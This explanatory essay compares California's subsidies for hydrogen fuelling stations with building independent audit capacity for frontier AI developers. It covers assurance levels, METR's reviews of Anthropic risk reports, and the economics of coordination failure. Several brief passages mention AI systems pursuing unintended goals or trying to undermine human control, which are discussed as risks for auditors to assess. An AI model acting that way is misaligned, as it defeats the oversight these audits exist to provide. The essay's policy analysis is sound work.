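# Hydrogen Stations and AI Audits: Building Shared Infrastructure Before Demand Exists

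## Hydrogen stations and AI audits: what each is and who pays for it

In an AI audit, independent auditors compare an AI company's safety claims, systems and working practices with a standard, using information the company does not make public. The most relevant companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. Few organisations can audit them today, and most checks depend on the developer's agreement, though Illinois will require audits from January 2028.

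Lawmakers hesitate to legally require AI audits while few auditors could carry them out, and would-be auditors hesitate to hire staff while few clients are required to pay for audits. This raises the question of whether someone should build auditing capacity before the law creates demand for it. California faced a roughly similar problem with hydrogen cars. Drivers would not buy cars they could not refuel, and stations could not make money until there were cars to serve, so the state put public money into stations. How far that experience helps with audits depends partly on what a station and an audit are, and on who pays for each.

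### How a hydrogen car gets its fuel

A fuel cell car is an electric car that makes its own electricity as it drives. Hydrogen flows from a tank into a stack of thin cells, each with a membrane between two electrodes. At the first electrode, the hydrogen splits into protons and electrons. The protons pass through the membrane, while the electrons travel through an outside circuit as the current that runs the motor. At the second electrode, the protons combine with oxygen from the air to form water. A small battery stores energy from braking and supplies power when demand suddenly rises, as described in IEEE's *Hydrogen Powered Vehicles*. The car feels much like a gasoline car to drive. It goes 300 to 400 miles on a tank and refuels in three to five minutes, according to NREL's *Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Basics* (2025), a page from a US government energy laboratory.

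Someone with a battery car and a parking space can plug in at home overnight, so the car is useful even without a public charger nearby. Hydrogen drivers can't refuel at home because an ordinary garage doesn't have the heavy equipment needed to get the fuel into a car. US producers make most hydrogen at or near the large industrial sites that use it, according to the Energy Department's information service in *Hydrogen Vehicles and Fueling Infrastructure* (2025). Hydrogen contains a lot of energy per kilogram but very little per litre, so the pump has to compress it. Cal State LA, a university with its own station, explains that filling at 5,000 pounds per square inch gives a driver slightly more than half a tank. A full tank takes 10,000, which is nearly 700 times atmospheric pressure.

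A hydrogen station needs at least storage tanks, a compressor, a chiller and a dispenser, according to an industry group's 2016 fact sheet, *What Do You Need to Know About Hydrogen Stations?* The fact sheet also describes the ways to supply a station. Trucks can deliver hydrogen as compressed gas, which keeps the site small but limits how much it can store. They can also deliver it as a liquid at −253°C, which allows more storage but takes up much more land, and the station must warm and compress the liquid before selling it. A station near a hydrogen pipeline can draw from it. A station can also make hydrogen on site by splitting water with electricity, as Cal State LA does.

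Hydrogen stored as a liquid slowly boils, and the tank vents the gas into the air. If customers come too rarely, the losses over time can be significant, according to the Alternative Fuels Data Center. A station with low utilisation (the amount it supplies divided by its nameplate capacity, or what it could supply if it always worked) therefore loses fuel as well as sales, which is a problem for anyone who builds ahead of demand.

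Stations are also often out of service. In their *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126*, Dwedari and Acharya, of California's energy and air agencies, put the network's average availability, the share of time a station is working and open to customers, at about 60 percent over the year to September 2025. They attribute the downtime to maintenance problems, equipment failures and interruptions in hydrogen supply. A map of stations therefore shows more than drivers can use on any given day.

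To get permits, a developer has to find a site that fits local land-use rules, apply to the city or county, and pass construction and fire inspections. The *Draft GO-Biz Hydrogen Permitting Guidebook* (Liu and Hamilton, 2026), written for the California governor's business office, describes laws from 2022 and 2024 that require every city and county to limit its review of a station to health and safety and to approve it administratively. Before opening, the developer fills the system with hydrogen and runs a series of tests, and a local official makes a final inspection, according to the same office's *SB 1291 Hydrogen Station Permit Streamlining Fact Sheet* (2023). The official works from established building codes and technical standards, while an AI auditor has few such standards to work from.

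### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation, often confused with an audit, is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measured how well publicly available models do at skills that matter for AI research. The models were improving quickly, and the skills were getting harder to measure. With a public model, a good set of tasks and enough computing budget, an outside group can run such a test without the developer's help or access to its internal records.

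METR did a different sort of work at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over eleven weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main product was an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team also used its access to check a risk report Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An audit is distinctive because it checks a developer's claims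 against private evidence and a stated standard, then reports whether the claims are justified.

The engagement had limits. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened, which helps, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also from METR, did a lighter review of another section of the same risk report, on misalignment, which is the danger of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can mostly judge whether the company's argument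 is coherent, but can do little to check whether the facts behind it are true.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to define the field. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", plus an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means within about a year of the best systems in existence. The standards can include laws, industry practice and the company's own published policies, so METR's check against Anthropic's own threshold fits the definition fairly well.

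Their audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The audits are also meant to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. An auditor could find the flagship chatbot well controlled but miss an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. Or the public interface could be secure while the servers holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are poorly protected, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

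Because audits differ widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much confidence an audit supports and what its readers must still take on trust.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they still take on trust | Feasibility, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable now | $300,000–$600,000 |
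| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings; safety documents, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, given investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
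| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a wholly new method of evasion | Uncertain; perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

Only AAL-1 counted as feasible when the paper appeared. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and the paper acknowledges that its cost figures are loose guesses. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but a company determined to deceive its auditors would probably succeed. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, should work even against a well-resourced company, or a state, that is trying hard to cheat.

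Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist, but they count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level. They concede that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its length and its use of internal data and interviews resemble AAL-2, but METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and an AAL-2 auditor should be able to switch off a model's safeguards and rerun a sample of the company's own tests.

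### What audit capacity is made of

Audit capacity means the people, methods, standards, secure access and organisations that audits require. A firm can hope to earn back the money it spends on its own staff, but it has much less hope of doing so when it spends on shared capacity that its competitors can use for free.

Each audit firm has its own staff, private test suites, client contracts and reputation. Staff are hard to find because an audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons, and many of the obvious candidates hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit and hire subcontractors for the parts it cannot do. They also propose training academics for the work. Training is neither clearly private nor clearly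 shared, since a firm pays for it but the employee can take it to a rival.

Standards are the clearest shared component. An early one, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest and limits on access, but there is still no accepted, detailed set of criteria for adequate safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" may be premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. This is a serious objection, at least for that kind of risk. An auditor can still confirm that a company ran the tests it said it ran, or followed its own release procedure, but more auditors would not settle whether passing those tests means the system is safe.

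Accreditation, the formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent, is also shared, because it lets any client or regulator tell a good auditor from a bad one without investigating each. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop where Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed to the lack of a clear framework showing which outside evaluators to trust, and in which areas.

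Secure access is a mixed case. An agreement to let one auditor into one company's offices serves those two parties, but a technique for providing secure access can serve everyone. One such technique is a sealed computing environment in which the auditor can test a model but not copy it, and the developer cannot watch the tests. The software group OpenMined has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so far only on small models that are not in commercial use.

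Hydrogen had its shared parts in place earlier. Dispensers have a separate nozzle for each of two standard pressures, and the high-pressure nozzle will not attach to a low-pressure car. A company building a station did not have to invent the nozzle or persuade the fire department that a hydrogen tank could be safe.

### Who builds, who uses, who pays and who benefits

Station developers build hydrogen stations and drivers use them. Drivers pay at the pump, but others have paid much of the cost. California's energy commission put $174 million into stations for passenger cars, and according to the 2016 fact sheet, carmakers were giving buyers about three years of free fuel. Drivers get most of the benefit because the stations let them use their cars, but the public also gets cleaner air, which is the reason for spending public money on stations.

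The "user" of an audit is hard to identify. The developer undergoes the audit and usually pays for it, but mostly other people rely on the result: business customers, investors, insurers, regulators, and members of the public who may never use the product but would be harmed if it helped somebody build a weapon. Unlike a driver buying hydrogen, a developer that buys an audit may get a result it doesn't want.

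A developer that pays for an audit can use it to reassure a cautious government buyer, help an insurer set a price, or as evidence of reasonable care in court. But a company deciding whether to spend a million dollars on an AAL-2 audit has no commercial reason to count the benefit to strangers, and competitors that skip the audit save the cost.

Being paid by the audited company also threatens an auditor's independence. Financial auditors have run into this problem repeatedly, and in other fields people doubt a firm's judgment when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 percent, and eleven to keep each below 10. There are not many more frontier developers than that in the world. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AAL-3 auditors to be paid by someone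 other than the companies they audit, and called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways to pay them.

Refusing the money only partly solves the problem, because an auditor funded by donations still needs the company's cooperation. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, according to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it did accept free use of the company's models and needed Anthropic to let it in. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR allowed any company to drop out silently before approving the release of its private information. It was also slow to contest redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.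 METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

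## When waiting is a coordination failure and when it is something else

Hydrogen stations and AI audits may be scarce because of a chicken-and-egg problem, in which two sides of a market each wait for the other to invest first. A temporary push can solve that, because once both sides have invested, they have good reason to stay. But people also avoid investments that would lose money however many others joined in, and the two situations can be very hard to tell apart for the first few years.

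### Two companies waiting for each other

Suppose one company is deciding whether to build hydrogen stations in a region, and another is deciding whether to sell hydrogen cars there. Each must commit before it knows what the other will do. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with the station builder's first in each pair.

| | Car maker sells cars | Car maker waits |
|---|---|---|
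| **Station builder builds** | +4, +4 | −6, 0 |
| **Station builder waits** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither company could do better by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria. If both companies invest, each earns $4 million and would lose that by pulling out. If both wait, each earns nothing, but a company that invested alone would lose $6 million. Mutual waiting is a coordination failure, an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome but persists because nobody gains by moving alone.

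Whether the companies invest depends on what each expects the other to do. If the builder thinks cars will come with probability p, its expected profit from building is 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, which is positive only when p is above 0.6. A builder who thinks cars are only slightly more likely than not to come should therefore still wait. The car maker can do the same calculation, so each company's doubt gives the other good reason to doubt.

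Coordination failures can be cheap to fix because neither company wants to cheat. Each only has to believe the other's promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by holding back even when the other cooperates, so agreements need enforcing. A government could offer to cover the station builder's loss if no cars arrive, which would let the builder go ahead without risk. Ideally, the car maker would see the stations going up and start selling cars, and the guarantee would cost nothing. If the cars arrived late, the government would have to pay for the builder's losses.

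Two companies could probably coordinate without a government. They could sign a contract, or one firm could do both jobs, as Tesla did when it built chargers for its own cars. One company could also go first, knowing that the other's best response was to follow. *Market Dynamics and Indirect Network Effects in Electric Vehicle Diffusion* (Yu, Li and Tong, 2015) models chargers and electric cars as a broadly similar sequential game. Going first is harder when the other side is thousands of drivers, because no single buyer can make a station profitable and each has to guess what the rest will do.

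### Many drivers and many stations

A product has an indirect network effect when it gains value as its complement becomes more common. Cars gain value as more fuel stations open, and stations gain value as more cars need them. This creates a feedback loop in which new stations help sell cars and the extra cars attract more stations.

Such a loop doesn't always sustain growth. If every 100 extra cars attract enough stations to sell another 40, those 40 lead to another 16, and so on, until the total settles at about 167. The feedback adds sales, but the market soon stops growing. If every 100 cars led to another 120 instead, sales would keep rising until the market ran short of buyers.

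The loop can also strengthen or weaken as the market grows. Two or three stations are of little use to most drivers, the next few dozen may make a hydrogen car practical, and later ones add less. A market like this can have a critical mass, the number of users or suppliers above which growth sustains itself. Below it, stations lose money and close, and drivers give up their cars.

Zhou and Li (2018), in *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, looked for this pattern in US data on electric car sales and charging stations. They estimate that more than half of metropolitan areas faced a critical mass constraint, and that subsidies could be much more effective if aimed at those areas. A small subsidy everywhere might leave many cities just short of the critical mass needed for a lasting effect.

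Critical mass can also take a long time to reach. In *Transition Challenges for Alternative Fuel Vehicle and Transportation Systems*, Struben and Sterman (2008) simulated how drivers adopt alternatives to gasoline cars, including hydrogen. Their model included fuel stations, falling production costs, drivers' own experience and word of mouth. People replace their cars slowly, so even a good new type of car takes years to become familiar. They found a threshold for lasting adoption, and subsidies and marketing had to continue for long periods before the market could sustain itself. A simulation depends on its assumptions, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. But the general point seems right, and a government that plans a temporary push of three or four years may be stopping too early.

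Private businesses face chicken-and-egg problems too, and some can solve them through pricing. *Chicken & Egg* (Caillaud and Jullien, 2003) models competing matchmakers, such as websites that introduce buyers to sellers. Nobody wants to join an empty one, so a matchmaker can divide and conquer by charging one group less than cost, or even paying them to join, and recovering the money from the other group. This competition can produce an efficient market, but some outcomes in the model are inefficient.

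The strategy requires somebody who can collect money from both sides. An independent station owner who sells cheap hydrogen helps to sell cars but gets no share of the car maker's profit. A car maker does profit from those sales, and car makers used a version of this strategy when they paid for hydrogen car buyers' fuel. A government that subsidises stations acts as the matchmaker but recovers the money from taxpayers, most of whom will never drive a hydrogen car.

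### How many cars a station needs

Suppose a hydrogen station pays $1,500 a day for rent, staff, maintenance and loan repayments, no matter how much fuel it sells. It earns $5 on each kilogram after paying for the hydrogen, its delivery and the electricity to compress it. To break even, it has to sell $1,500 ÷ $5 = 300 kg a day. If the average car uses 0.7 kg a day, the station's critical mass is about 429 cars.

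One station is enough for a taxi fleet that returns to the same depot every night, but most private drivers care about coverage, the share of the need that is within reach of some supplier. If a region needs fifty stations before ordinary drivers will consider the car, and each station has the costs above, the network needs about 21,400 cars to break even. With only 5,000 cars, the stations would together sell 3,500 kg each day and earn $17,500 toward daily fixed costs of $75,000, losing about $21 million a year. Somebody has to cover losses like these until the other 16,400 cars arrive. If they arrive, the subsidy can end.

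If the margin is zero, because the station pays as much for hydrogen as drivers are willing to pay for it, the station loses $1,500 a day whether it has 429 customers or 4,000. If the margin is negative, each new customer increases the loss.

With 5,000 cars on the road, the fifty zero-margin stations would lose about $27 million a year, compared with $21 million for the fifty that could eventually make a profit. Both groups of owners would say they need more cars, and both could be sincere. Total early losses are therefore weak evidence about whether a market is worth rescuing.

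A station with a good margin can still fail if it is unreliable. A station with a nameplate capacity of 400 kg a day and California's average availability of 60 percent can supply roughly 240 kg a day. That is less than the 300 kg it needs, no matter how high demand is.

Margins can change as a market grows, which makes the diagnosis harder. Larger plants and fuller delivery trucks might make hydrogen cheaper. If the margin is zero today but would rise to $5 once there was enough demand for a large plant, the market still has a coordination problem, and the hydrogen producer is one more company waiting for the others. The diagnosis depends on the margin at full scale, which nobody can observe in advance. Two people looking at the same loss-making stations can disagree about further subsidies because only one of them expects costs to fall with volume.

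### Three situations that look like coordination failure

With different numbers, the same two companies can be waiting for quite different reasons. The profits here are again invented, in millions of dollars.

| Why the companies wait | Profit for each if both invest in hydrogen | Profit for each if neither does | Benefit to outsiders if both invest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | +4 | 0 | 0 | A temporary push |
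| Hydrogen costs too much at any scale | −2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| The benefit falls on outsiders | −2 | 0 | +10 | Lasting support or compulsion |
| A rival already serves the need | +4 | +6 | 0 | None |

The best evidence that hydrogen costs too much comes from the busiest and most reliable stations, excluding any public funding they receive. If those stations lose money on every kilogram, and there is no credible way for the cost to fall, more drivers won't make the other stations profitable. Quiet stations are much less informative because they would lose money whether or not hydrogen costs too much. Research might still find a cheaper way to make hydrogen, but that possibility doesn't justify building fifty stations, only funding the research.

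The companies' accounts look just as bad when the benefit goes to outsiders. In the table, the two companies lose $4 million between them while other people gain $10 million, so the investment is worth making but neither company will make it. Identifying this case requires measuring the benefit to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. With cars, the usual example is cleaner air. Drivers breathe very little of their own exhaust, so few would have chosen to pay for catalytic converters, and governments got them into cars by regulating emissions. A temporary subsidy doesn't solve this kind of problem because the companies leave when it ends.

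A market can have outside benefits and a coordination problem at once. Suppose the station in the earlier example loses $1 on each kilogram, but replacing gasoline with that kilogram is worth $6 to the people nearby. A permanent payment of $6 would raise the margin to $5, and the station would again need 429 cars. The region would need both the permanent payment and temporary support to get through the early years. A government that provided only one could easily conclude, wrongly, that subsidies don't work.

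When hydrogen has a rival, it could be profitable and still be the wrong choice. In the table, each company can earn $6 million from something else, such as battery cars and chargers, so neither would gain by moving to hydrogen, even if both moved. The useful evidence is what people buy when both products are fully available. If drivers who live near a reliable hydrogen station still prefer battery cars at similar prices, more stations probably won't change their minds.

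However, the existence of a rival is weak evidence that waiting isn't a coordination failure, because an established network can keep out a better one. Gasoline was already serving drivers when modern hydrogen and battery cars arrived. If hydrogen would earn each company $8 million instead of $4 million, but only if both switched, neither would risk switching alone, and their waiting would be a coordination failure.

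A market could collapse after a subsidy ends for several reasons. The government may have stopped at 10,000 cars when the network needed 21,400, no number of cars may have been enough, or the public may have been paying for a benefit that drivers would never buy for themselves. If the market keeps growing after the subsidy ends, that is much better evidence that a temporary subsidy was the right remedy, but it comes too late to inform the original decision.

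Comparing similar cities can help identify a coordination failure, since a market with two equilibria can produce high adoption in one city and almost none in another. But it is hard to know whether the cities are similar. A city with almost no adoption could be stuck in the low-adoption equilibrium, or the product could be unappealing there for some reason missing from the data. Liu (2022), in *Who Should be Subsidized for Electric Vehicles?*, also warns that the possibility of several equilibria makes network effects harder to estimate.

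### Whether to subsidise chargers or cars

If the problem is coordination, a government still has to decide which side of the market to support. Most of the good evidence comes from battery cars. In *The market for electric vehicles*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2017) used quarterly data on electric car sales and new charging stations in 353 US metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2013. They found that more electric cars led to more charging stations, and that more stations led to more car sales, with the second effect stronger.

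US buyers could claim a federal tax credit of up to $7,500 during those years. Li and colleagues estimate that the credit accounted for about 40 percent of electric car sales, and that the feedback loop explained 40 percent of those sales. So out of every 100 cars sold, about 24 were due directly to the lower price and another 16 to the feedback loop. Spending the same money on chargers could have been more than twice as effective at increasing sales.

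Feedback of that strength matches the earlier example in which 100 extra cars eventually became 167, so on average it increased the subsidy's effect without making growth self-sustaining. But Zhou and Li's results suggest that this average hid big differences between cities.

Norway had a more developed market, where electric cars' share of new car sales rose from almost zero in 2010 to more than 20 percent in 2015. *Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets* (Springel, 2020) combined records of every new car registered in those years with data on public chargers. In Springel's model, households choose a car based on price, features and nearby chargers, and charging companies enter a county if they expect enough electric cars there to repay their upfront costs.

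Separating cause from effect is hard because chargers and electric cars encourage each other, and an environmentally minded county might have more of both. Springel used differences in charger subsidies between counties and years to isolate the effect of chargers on car sales. To isolate the effect of cars on chargers, Springel used the density of gas stations, assuming that fewer stations mean less competition, more expensive gasoline and more reason to buy an electric car. This second approach is weaker because places with few gas stations differ in other ways too, but the results were similar when Springel used access to bus lanes instead.

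Springel estimates that a higher price for the Nissan Leaf reduced sales of other electric cars, because fewer Leafs meant fewer chargers for everybody. This is a distinctive sign of network effects, since a car's competitors normally sell more when its price rises. The drop in sales was largest in the early years, when chargers were scarce, and shrank as the network grew.

Springel then used the model to estimate what would have happened without each subsidy. Every 100 million kroner ($12.39 million) spent on chargers led to 1,423 extra electric car purchases, compared with 502 for the same amount spent on making cars cheaper. That is about $8,700 per extra car for chargers and $24,700 for price subsidies. One likely reason for the gap is that price subsidies also go to people who would have bought the car anyway. Springel cites a US estimate that 70 percent of federal tax credits went to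 such households.

Discounts on cars still accounted for over 90 percent of the extra sales, because Norway spent around thirty times as much on them as on chargers. The first chargers in a county made a big difference to buyers, but later ones made less. Past a certain level of spending, the money raised sales more as a discount on cars, and a mixture of the two worked best.

This reversal comes partly from Springel's model, which assumes that each additional charger matters less to buyers than the one before. But *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (van Dijk, Delacrétaz and Lanz, 2022) used a more flexible method on data from 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017, and its results also favor providing chargers early. The case for building some infrastructure first therefore seems fairly strong, at least in Norway, and it is stronger than the case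 for continuing to build far ahead of demand.

Studies of other countries have reached different conclusions. *Indirect network effects and policy implications* (Xing, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that in China, car subsidies were more cost-effective than charger subsidies. *Adjustable product attributes, indirect network effects, and subsidy design* (Remmy, 2022) found that in Germany, large purchase subsidies were the best way to maximise electric car sales. Unlike Springel's model, Remmy's allows manufacturers to redesign their cars in response to a subsidy. Germany's support scheme nearly doubled electric car sales between 2012 and 2018, but it also distorted manufacturers' choices of driving range.

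Local conditions may also change how much drivers need chargers. Fang and colleagues argue in VoxChina that China's high-speed trains helped electric cars spread by easing worries about range. A family that takes the train for long trips can manage with a car that has a short range.

Subsidies can also attract the wrong suppliers. *Subsidizing Industry Growth in a Market with Lemons* (Wang and Xing, 2025), a study of Chinese electric cars from 2012 to 2018, warns that a badly designed subsidy can draw in makers of poor cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones before buying, the bad ones damage the whole industry's reputation and slow its growth. A push toward critical mass could then backfire. The danger is presumably greater for a service such as auditing, where even the customer may struggle to judge the quality of the work.

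None of these estimates transfers directly to hydrogen. Since hydrogen drivers can't refuel at home, the first stations should matter more to buyers than the first public chargers did. But a hydrogen station is much bigger than a charger, so the same budget buys far fewer stations.

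## California's hydrogen stations, 2004 to 2026

California has been trying to build hydrogen stations ahead of hydrogen cars since 2004. That year, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger issued an executive order telling state agencies to plan a "Hydrogen Highway" that would bring the fuel within reach of every Californian by 2010. Steady funding came only with a 2007 law that created the Clean Transportation Program, which the California Energy Commission runs. The commission chose the program's first seven hydrogen stations in 2010. Stations from that round took a median of about four years to open.

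A second law, in 2013, directed the commission to put $20 million a year toward at least 100 public stations, and the pace picked up. The 2013 funding round covered 25 stations and the 2016 round another 17, according to the state's latest annual assessment, by Dwedari and Acharya. In 2018 Governor Jerry Brown raised the goal to 200, but the state was still far from reaching it seven years later, according to RTO Insider's *Calif. Lagging on Hydrogen Fueling Station Target, CARB Finds* (2025). The 2019 round was much more ambitious, including 50 stations for the oil company Shell.

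For a few years the plan seemed to be working. Drivers bought 3,197 hydrogen cars in 2021, the most in any year, and fuel sales peaked at 7,651 kg a day in the last quarter of 2022. Stations kept opening after demand had started to fall. Their number peaked about a year after fuel sales did, in November 2023, when the California Energy Commission (2023) reported 66, probably including some that were out of service.

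California never reached its target of 100 hydrogen stations. In October 2023, legislators dropped the target and instead required the commission to spend at least 15 percent of the program's money on stations until the network is sufficient or until July 2030.

### Shell's exit and the Colton explosion

By then Shell had cancelled all 50 of its planned stations and given up $41 million in grants. In February 2024 it announced it was permanently closing its seven existing stations. San Francisco lost every station, and the Sacramento area lost all but one. Iwatani, a Japanese gas supplier, cancelled 11 planned stations, and the oil refiner Phillips 66 turned down a grant for four.

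The total had fallen to 62 stations by July 2024, according to the California Air Resources Board's *2024 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* (2024). Toyota, which makes the Mirai, the best-known hydrogen car, gave some affected drivers rental cars and money for fuel. Other drivers sued the company, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that August. By November only 42 stations were open, and another 20 had been offline for more than 30 days, many for over a year, according to the California Energy Commission (2025).

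Service improved in 2025. The commission had awarded $9.4 million to Iwatani and to FirstElement Fuel, which runs the True Zero stations, to make 45 existing stations more reliable. FirstElement reopened five stations in Southern California by adding three delivery trailers. The Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership, an industry group that includes carmakers, fuel suppliers and public agencies, reported in its *H2FCP 2025 Annual Report* that 51 stations were working at the end of the year, with average availability of about 90 percent. A new Chevron station near Los Angeles brought the number to 52 on February 23, 2026.

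Late the next evening, a trailer of compressed hydrogen exploded at a storage yard in Colton, east of Los Angeles, where technicians were working on hydrogen trucks. Early news coverage, such as ABC7's *1 dead, 1 other injured after hydrogen truck explosion in Colton* (2026), reported one dead and one injured. In July the Clean Hydrogen Partnership (2026), a European body with a database of hydrogen accidents, listed two deaths, so the injured person seems to have died later. The partnership still listed the cause as unknown.

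Operators stopped filling high-pressure trailers during the investigation, and 21 stations lost their supply. On April 2, deliveries of liquid hydrogen to True Zero's larger stations also stopped, and they took about a week to resume, according to the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *California Hydrogen Network Update*. At one point only nine stations in the state were available. CBS News found drivers in Los Angeles pushing and towing their cars to a station that was rationing fuel.

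| Date | Open | Out of service |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42 | 20 |
| September 2025 | 50 | 11 |
| Early April 2026 | 31 | 25 |
| October 2026 | 42 | 13 |

In the first two rows, a station counts as out of service only after 30 days offline. The October 2026 figures come from the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *Webinar Recap* (2026), which attributes nine of the 13 outages to the February accident. It also reports 87 percent availability for September, but this seems to cover only the 42 open stations. Counting the other 13 as zero, as the state does, gives about 66 percent.

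### What the network could supply and what drivers bought

Dwedari and Acharya's figures for 2025 are the most complete for the market before the accident. If all 61 stations had worked all the time, they could have fuelled about 58,900 cars. California had 14,128 in April 2025, down from 14,429 a year earlier, the first recorded fall. Utilisation in the second quarter was 13 percent.

Drivers paid an average of $35.47 per kg for hydrogen that quarter, up from $14.95 three years earlier. A hydrogen car goes about two and a half times as far as a gasoline car on the same energy, so the 2025 price was equivalent to a little over $14 per gallon of gasoline. Filling an empty tank could cost $180.

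Dwedari and Acharya estimate that, after allowing for breakdowns, the network could serve about 34,300 cars. This looks too low because it discounts the 11 broken stations twice. They multiply the capacity of the 50 working stations, enough for 54,450 cars, by 63 percent, the average availability over the year to June 2025, but that average already counts the broken stations as zero. Applying 63 percent to the capacity of all 61 stations gives about 37,100 cars. The true number could be higher still if the average gives each station equal weight, because the broken stations were mostly small. They made up 18 percent of the stations but less than 8 percent of the capacity.

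On either estimate, the network had more than twice the capacity the cars needed. The state assumes each car uses 0.7 kg a day, but drivers bought only about 0.3 kg a day per registered car, or 4,224 kg in total. Fuel sales had dropped 45 percent from their 2022 peak, while the latest fall in the number of cars was only 2 percent. Many owners had apparently kept their hydrogen cars but stopped driving them much.

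The number of cars has since fallen faster. The California Energy Commission (2026) counts only cars whose registration is current or has lapsed by less than 35 days. By its count, the number of hydrogen cars fell almost 8 percent, from 12,957 at the end of 2024 to 11,940 at the end of 2025. The later number appears in the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *State's Progress on Zero-Emission Vehicles (ZEV) Sales* (2026). These totals aren't comparable with the 14,128, because the Air Resources Board uses a different method.

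The hypothetical station in the earlier example needed 429 cars, or sales of 300 kg a day, to break even. In 2025, California had about 283 cars per working station, and the average working station sold about 84 kg a day. Real costs differ from those in the example, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The planned expansion would have widened the gap, because developers expected 112 stations by 2030 and the California Air Resources Board (2025) projected only 16,210 cars by 2028, or about 145 per station.

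### Spare capacity in the wrong places

Spare hydrogen capacity in Los Angeles doesn't help a driver in Sacramento. In 2025, Greater Los Angeles had 9,065 hydrogen cars and enough working capacity for 32,964. The San Francisco Bay Area had 3,032 cars and capacity for 18,051. The Sacramento area had 1,251 cars and only one station, among the oldest in the state, with capacity for 563.

Regional totals can also hide local shortages. The Bay Area had plenty of capacity, mostly around San Jose and Oakland, but the city of San Francisco had no station for the 223 hydrogen cars registered there. Their drivers had to leave the city to refuel, and the station they drove to might be broken.

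Sacramento's shortage was slightly less severe than it looks. If drivers there used only 0.3 kg of hydrogen a day each, the California average, they would need about 375 kg a day in total. The station could supply 394 kg a day if it never broke down, but only about 250 kg at the statewide availability of 63 percent.

In September 2024 the commission offered $10 million for new stations in Sacramento and San Francisco. None of the three applications it received proposed a new station. One developer won $1.5 million to finish three stations elsewhere that the state had already funded. Dwedari and Acharya take this as a sign that the industry wanted to make its existing stations reliable first. They may be right, but the lack of proposals also suggests that developers didn't expect to make money even where the shortage was most obvious and the state was offering to pay part of the cost. The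 next two stations in the Sacramento area may not open until 2028.

Changes in the number of cars don't match the shortages, either. Over the year to April 2025, registrations fell by 318 in Greater Los Angeles, which had capacity for more than three times its cars, and rose by 216 in the Sacramento area, which had the worst shortage in the state. Ample capacity nearby wasn't enough to keep people in hydrogen cars.

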